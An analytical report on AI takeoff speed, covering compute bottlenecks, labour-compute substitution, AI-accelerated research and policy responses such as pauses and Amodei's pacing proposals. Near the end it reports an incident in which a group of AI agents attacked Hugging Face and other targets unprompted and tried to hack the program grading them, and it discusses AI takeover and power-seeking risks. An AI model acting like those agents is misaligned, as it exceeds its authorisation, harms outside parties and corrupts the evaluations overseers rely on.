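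Research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would lower *r*. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

### Gains that depend on the size of training runs

The ratio is calculated as if research produced all of the measured improvement in algorithms. Some of it may come from larger training runs instead, because some algorithms save more compute in larger runs.

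In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) experimented on small language models with up to 29 million parameters. They removed improvements from a modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements each saved less than half the compute, and all of them together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. These gains didn't grow noticeably with scale.

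The switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer was different, because the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, and estimate that algorithms at that size had become 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more at larger scales, accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

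At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same algorithms yield only about a 20-fold gain. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so 10¹⁶ FLOP was typical around 2013. A developer whose compute had stayed at that level would have gained about 20-fold from the next decade of research, instead of over 3,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is 37% of the larger one. If the same proportion applied to future research, an *r* of 2.1 would fall to about 0.8 on fixed compute. This correction is crude, but it is large enough to cancel the effect of assuming tenfold instead of threefold progress.

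It also undermines the formula for effective compute, which multiplies training compute by a separate factor for algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative in an appendix:

> usual formula: capability = algorithms × training compute
>
> alternative: capability = (algorithms or training compute, whichever is smaller) × training compute

Suppose algorithm quality and training compute are both at 100 units. Doubling algorithm quality alone doubles capability in the usual formula but adds nothing in the alternative, because the training runs are too small to benefit. Doubling both quadruples capability in either formula. If the alternative were true, AI researchers on a fixed cluster could invent better algorithms indefinitely without producing better AI, and takeoff would be only as fast as compute growth allowed.

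Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because developers with growing budgets had good reason to look for algorithms that work best in large runs. AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for different ones.

The evidence for scale dependence also comes from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across several orders of magnitude, and better tuning might have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage. Their study covers innovations up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the reinforcement learning behind recent progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used real models of many sizes, credited the Transformer with only a sevenfold gain, or about 20% of all progress over nine years on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues put its share at 72%.

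The benefits of better data may depend less on scale than those of better architectures. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), trained small models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combining them improved efficiency by 57% a year, which implies an *r* of only 0.4 if research effort tripled each year. That estimate is probably too low for leading developers, since the study leaves out private methods, synthetic data and post-training.

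Epoch AI notes that AI improved considerably in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation. AI researchers could speed up this kind of progress by testing many ways to select data. But Patel and Han warn that most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same web pages, and that developers can improve a fixed stock of pages only so far. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a data shortage would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

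### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Algorithms that work at any scale still need testing, and experiments take compute. If more or better thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments, millions of AI researchers on a fixed cluster will spend most of their time waiting for results.

How far thinking can make up for experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. This is the percentage by which a developer raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The next table holds compute constant and increases only labour. It combines the two with equal weights, using the formula Davidson applies to tasks.

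| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 88 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 270 times | 250,000 times | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a million times as much labour only doubles output. Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that research could speed up enormously before reaching it. The ceiling also depends on how scarce compute is at the start. If compute had a weight of 10% instead of 50%, the ceiling in the first row would be ten times the initial output instead of twice.

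Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. They used data on wages, compute prices, staff numbers and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This implies an elasticity of about 2.6, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

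Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, where each experiment is about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Companies didn't respond by using more researchers per experiment. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.1, which isn't statistically different from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

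Neither estimate is reliable. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The first estimate also falls to 0.9 if Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. The second is weak because they had no direct data on research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

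The extra hardware that comes with a high requirement might speed up research, depending on which measure is right. Even if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, developers need fewer of them if small experiments predict the results of large ones. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over, the same compute is enough for 1,000 times as many experiments. AI systems might become better than human researchers at making such predictions. But Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that the most valuable discoveries are the hardest to predict this way, because an algorithm like the Transformer shows only a small part of its advantage in a small run.

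Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to a software-only acceleration. His model with Houlden includes this need but assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between compute and research labour, so the need for experiments slows research but never caps its pace. Their forecast that a large acceleration is more likely than not therefore depends on the elasticity not being well below 1.

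A later paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. This responds to the claim that bottlenecks will stop AI-driven growth in general, but it is weaker evidence about a fixed stock of compute, because in their model higher economic output also funds more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't settle the question either. It models when AI can replace human researchers but deliberately leaves out the limits from experiments and training compute.

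### Whether AI has already accelerated AI research

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about one point for every 15% increase in effective compute. If *r* is 1, developers need 15% more research effort to get that increase from algorithms alone. In that case, the loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by more than 15%.

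Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate. The survey also measured the productivity of people, who are only one input to research.

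The threshold depends on *r*, however, and so on how fast algorithms improve:

> research gain needed per point ≈ 15% ÷ r

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the threshold falls to about 9%, and if they improve tenfold, it falls to 7%. A fourfold gain in productivity would then be enough to reach it. But Anthropic doesn't believe its research has even doubled in speed, and a doubling would amount to only about 4% per point. If much of the measured progress in algorithms came from larger training runs, *r* on fixed compute is lower and the threshold is higher. The threshold would be 19% at an *r* of 0.8.

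On balance, this suggests the loop wasn't yet sustaining itself by mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about what happens next, because the average over 16 points hides any recent rise. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Some of the AI companies' own data suggest that AI is becoming more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI increased the share of its research compute that goes to AI coding 100-fold, which shows that it considers the work worth paying for. But neither figure measures how much faster algorithms improve, and a company could also use much more AI because it has become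 cheaper or because there are many small jobs for it to do.

METR measured improvement more directly in a test described by Cunningham and colleagues. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 in labour when humans find it. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results fit the idea that AI quickly finds the easy improvements in a program and then gets stuck, but they come from a single run on one task, and newer models may do better.

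AI could also speed up only some parts of training. Suppose a training run uses half its compute for each of two processes, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times as efficient. The whole run becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still uses as much compute as before. Progress might accelerate rapidly for a few months and then return to its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it is likely, since AI is better at problems where it can check its answers easily.

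### What would show that takeoff no longer depends on compute

A developer could test whether software progress can accelerate without additional compute by keeping its cluster and its largest training run the same size while AI takes over more of the research. Progress would be accelerating if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took less time than the last. This would have to continue for many doublings, because easy improvements could explain the first few. The developer would also have to confirm the gains in full-size training runs, on new tasks as well as familiar benchmarks.

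Even this wouldn't show that the amount of compute is irrelevant, because a larger cluster might still produce a faster acceleration. To test this, the developer could give equally capable teams the same number of AI researchers but different amounts of compute for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a team with a tenth of the compute would progress half as fast. If the two teams progressed at about the same speed, labour would be able to replace experiments. If the team with less compute almost stopped, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute would be well below 1.

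Cunningham and colleagues suggest similar experiments with randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute, but note that they would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected twice the researchers to help almost as much as doubling both, compute would probably not be the main limit today. It could still become the limit once AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand.

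## How to plan if early arrival and fast takeoff come together

Nobody has run the experiments that would show how much software progress depends on compute, so governments and AI developers have to plan without knowing how strongly early arrival and fast takeoff are linked. The strength of that link affects how likely they are to face both at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that early arrival and fast takeoff each have a probability of 0.4. If they are independent, the probability of both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If fast takeoff instead has a probability of 0.65 when AGI arrives early and about 0.23 when it arrives late, its overall probability is still 0.4, but the probability of both rises to 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26.

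Two hypothetical preparations show why the difference matters. One is a ten-year programme that starts now, such as negotiating a treaty and training its inspectors, and it finishes in time only if AGI comes late. The other is a two-year emergency response that starts when AI reaches the 20% threshold, and it finishes in time only if takeoff is slow. Each has a 60% chance of finishing in time, however strongly early arrival and fast takeoff are linked. But both fail only if AGI comes early and takeoff is fast, so a stronger link makes it more likely that a planner who pursues both will have neither ready in time.

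| Probability of fast takeoff if AGI comes early | Probability of both | Probability that at least one preparation finishes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 (no link) | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The first row represents a forecaster who is sure of the compute requirement and unsure mainly about the gap, so she would take early arrival as a sign of a slow takeoff.

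The link between early arrival and fast takeoff matters more as evidence for early arrival builds up. If a planner became certain that AGI would come early, she would raise her probability of a fast takeoff from 0.4 to 0.65 in the last row but leave it at 0.4 in the middle row.

### What people lose in a fast takeoff

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons to care about takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, people have less time between the first clear evidence of danger, such as an AI system that seeks power against its developers' wishes, and the point where they can no longer respond. Fewer people will also be paying attention by then. Economic statistics may not help, because AI's effect on the economy may appear only long after developers have built dangerous systems.

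A faster takeoff also leaves safety researchers less time to work on the systems where their research may be most useful. Before developers build AI that could threaten humanity's survival, they may build similar systems that aren't yet that dangerous. Davidson expects alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, to be especially valuable on those earlier systems.

His third concern is that one company or country could gain an advantage large enough to dominate the rest. This is more likely if AI progress has little time to spread around the world, because fewer companies and countries will have advanced systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people could use AI to seize control of a country or an AI company before AI is capable of taking over on its own. More powerful AI might later be unable to restore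 the balance, because the people who seized power would control it.

When takeoff is fast only because the gap is narrow, AGI arrives later and people have more years to prepare. They don't get those extra years if a low compute requirement for full automation makes AGI arrive early and takeoff fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years to show how faster change would affect decisions. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they'd been forced to decide within 24 hours.

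The danger is that AI may speed up research tenfold while people think, and institutions act, no faster than before. During the COVID pandemic, a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the US drug regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who give this example, are mostly describing the period after AI can replace human researchers, so it illustrates the danger of a fast software feedback loop more than that of a quick move from 20% to 100% automation.

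### Where to put the effort

These losses are the main argument for concentrating on the early and fast case. Work that helps in that case has to start soon, and because few others will be ready, each additional person or dollar may make more difference. The opposing argument is that a rushed effort may achieve little, while in slower cases people have time to train researchers, build institutions and correct mistakes.

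The link affects how strong the first argument has to be. If the stakes are equal in every case and the early and fast case has a probability of 0.16, a project that helps only in that case has to be more than 5.3 times as effective as one that helps only in the other three to be the better choice. At a probability of 0.26, it has to be more than 2.8 times as effective.

In practice, planners divide their effort among several cases, and additional effort on any one case has diminishing returns. If each doubling of the effort on a case brings the same benefit, the best division gives each case a share equal to its probability. The link between early arrival and fast takeoff then raises the share for the early and fast case from 16% to 26%, a substantial change that still leaves most of the effort for the other cases.

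Experience from writing *AI 2027* suggests that preparing for early arrival and fast takeoff may not be very effective. In the AXRP interview, Lifland describes the ending in which the leading developer slows down after warning signs. The company is only a few months ahead of China, so it can't thoroughly test whether its safety improvements work, and things turn out well partly through luck. Lifland and his co-writers also tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown, in case alignment took more than two or three months to solve, but they couldn't make the international politics realistic. This is a few forecasters' judgement about one scenario, but it is a reason to doubt that preparing for the fastest cases always has the highest return.

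The argument for slower cases also has a weakness, because work done today for a slow takeoff could become redundant unless later workers and AI systems can't do it quickly. If takeoff is slow, many more people will work on these problems once AI is visibly changing the economy, and capable AI will help them. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about medicine. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, money spent now on searching by hand brings benefits only until then.

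A specific plan written now is more likely to remain useful if takeoff is early and fast, because governments, companies and laws will be much like today's. Davidson notes that a slow takeoff gives weaker AI time to change the world, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity or between rival countries. A detailed plan might not fit that changed world, so he suggests that general influence may be more useful than specific plans in a slow takeoff.

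### What planners can prepare now

The forecaster who updated the Full Takeoff Model in early 2025 recommends putting significant resources into preparing for short timelines while staying flexible in case they prove wrong. He expects a window of one to five years in which society takes AI seriously and can still act. His examples of preparation include draft laws for AI systems that raise the risk of biological, chemical or nuclear attacks, and plans for how governments should organise their own AI projects. Lawmakers can pass a draft quickly after an emergency, and little effort is wasted if the emergency never comes.

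He warns against desperate gambles, because a measure that makes sense if only months remain could do harm if takeoff lasts several years. For example, a government that nationalised its AI companies overnight might regret it if it turned out to have had five years to design a better policy.

Planners also have to decide what should trigger an emergency plan. In the update's central scenario, partial automation hardly speeds up AI progress until AI does more than 80% of AI research. AI then improves more in the two years around full automation than in the previous decade. A government that waited to see progress accelerate would therefore start acting near the end of takeoff. The share of research that AI can do would give an earlier signal, although current measures of it give widely different results.

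MacAskill and Moorhouse describe work that can't wait for better AI. Some of it takes years, such as negotiating treaties. Officials who will make decisions during the transition also need background knowledge that they may not be able to acquire once it has begun. Political terms last years and replacing a chief executive can take months, so the people in charge at that point will mostly be those who already hold office or run AI companies. Responsible leaders therefore need to be chosen before takeoff.

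Other opportunities disappear when it becomes clear who is winning. While the United States and China are both unsure who will build superintelligence first, they might agree that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. Similarly, almost everyone within a country may support rules against seizing power until particular people see that they could benefit from a seizure. The agreement between the two countries would still need a way to bind the winner, which is hard to design when the winner may soon be far stronger than everyone else.

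Several of their other proposals take less time to put in place. Governments can remove procurement rules that would keep officials from using advanced AI in a crisis. Researchers can collect data and write well-defined questions so that AI can help with safety work as soon as it is capable enough. If AI progress is very fast, getting that help even a few months earlier could make a large difference.

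### Slowing takeoff down

Planners can also try to change which case they face. Altman's 2023 argument for early arrival with a slow takeoff was one such attempt. In the invented example, success would move probability from the early and fast case to the early and slow one. Hurrying towards AGI does this only if it also slows takeoff. If AGI arrives early because the compute requirement is low and the gap is narrow, takeoff is faster instead.

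A pause in training is meant to gain time directly, but unused hardware can build up during it. How much this matters depends on when the pause begins. Suppose the gap is three orders of magnitude and effective compute normally grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. All developers stop training for two years, while chip makers triple the world's AI computing power every year. When training resumes, developers have nine times as much hardware. If they can use all of it at once, they cross almost one order of magnitude of the gap immediately and the rest in 1.9 years.

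| Two-year pause | AGI arrives, counted from the start of the pause (years) | Takeoff time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Just before AI reaches the 20% threshold | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Just after AI reaches the 20% threshold | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Both pauses delay AGI by a little over a year. The earlier one shortens takeoff, and the later one lengthens it, because people spend the pause with systems that can already do a fifth of cognitive work. After either pause, AI improves faster than it would have without one. The example probably exaggerates this speedup, because investors would order fewer chips if AI stopped improving.

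Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reaches a similar conclusion about timing for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Davidson makes the same argument for valuing time with systems close to the dangerous ones. The argument applies less to treaties and training, which could have benefited from the extra years after 2023.

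Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace. The first is that he thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a large group of AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

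His plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others can verify the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where laws hinder such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

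### A speed limit on self-improvement

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for a law. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

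Such a rule affects the speed of takeoff more than the date of arrival, since it matters most when AI does most of the research. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, at most four to six generations of AI could each help build the next within a year. By comparison, in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the first doubling of software efficiency after AI takes over research takes about 11 days. But the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so developers could make larger improvements between generations, and older models could keep working during the wait.

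Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that exceed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, though he proposes no specific values. A cap on compute would do little to slow progress from better algorithms, which could drive much of a fast takeoff. Capability thresholds avoid that problem, but chips could still accumulate while regulators hold a model back, so developers could advance quickly once they met the safety conditions.

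Anthropic has taken smaller steps of its own. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' since mid-October, and that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model's results to improve the capabilities of later models. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments and does not promise to keep them.

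At the growth rate in the example, effective compute rises by about 0.13 orders of magnitude in six weeks, or 4% of a three-order-of-magnitude gap. Even if every developer waited six weeks, takeoff would barely change. If only Anthropic waits, the main effect may be to let its competitors catch up a little. The value of the delay therefore depends mostly on what the reassigned staff achieve and whether other companies follow.

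### Who would have to slow down

Amodei's condition for slowing down is that it must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restricting chip exports and protecting models better against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would give American companies more room to slow down, but they also make an agreement with China harder. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

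If China doesn't join, democratic countries could slow down only for about as long as their lead lasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough that this objection is weaker than Amodei suggests. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included everyone would be desirable. If so, the main obstacle is getting others to agree. Otherwise, Amodei needs a better argument that developers can build AI safely, which Mowshowitz doesn't find in the essay.

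Voluntary commitments also depend on companies acting against their own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection by asking for binding rules, because a single company that ignores a voluntary standard could endanger everyone. Mowshowitz doubts that the proposed risk reports and audits would have enough force, and thinks companies already give evaluators less access than they promised.

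Others think no slowdown would be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban doesn't depend on guessing takeoff speed correctly, but it needs the same international enforcement as a long pause, and needs it indefinitely.

Elon Musk, who endorsed the September essay, expects research to continue at its current pace but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would slow AI's impact but not its capabilities. Developers would gain time to test their systems, but the public would see fewer warnings, and fewer people would have access to the most capable AI. That would worsen two of the three losses Davidson describes, unless outside evaluators could see what the companies were withholding.

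### If the link proves weak

Suppose early arrival has a probability of 0.4 and raises the probability of fast takeoff only from 0.4 to 0.45. The probability of both is then 0.18, close to the 0.16 it would be if the two were independent. A planner would have little reason to give the early and fast case special priority, or to treat evidence for early arrival as a sign that takeoff will be fast.

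Most of the specific preparations would still be worthwhile. Draft laws and emergency plans take little effort to prepare and are useful whenever takeoff is fast, even if AGI comes late. In every case, agreements to share power have to be made before anyone knows who will win. Pacing would also keep most of its value, because it targets takeoff speed directly and fast takeoff still has a probability of 0.4.

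A weaker link between early arrival and fast takeoff would mainly strengthen the case for long projects. If the probability of a fast takeoff given early arrival were 0.45 instead of 0.65, early arrival would more often come with a slow takeoff, so people who started a treaty or training programme too late to finish before takeoff would more often have time to finish it during takeoff. If the link were negative, early arrival would usually bring several years of partial automation. Planners who expected AGI soon would then do better to prepare institutions that can adapt repeatedly than to write a single plan for a crisis lasting a few months.
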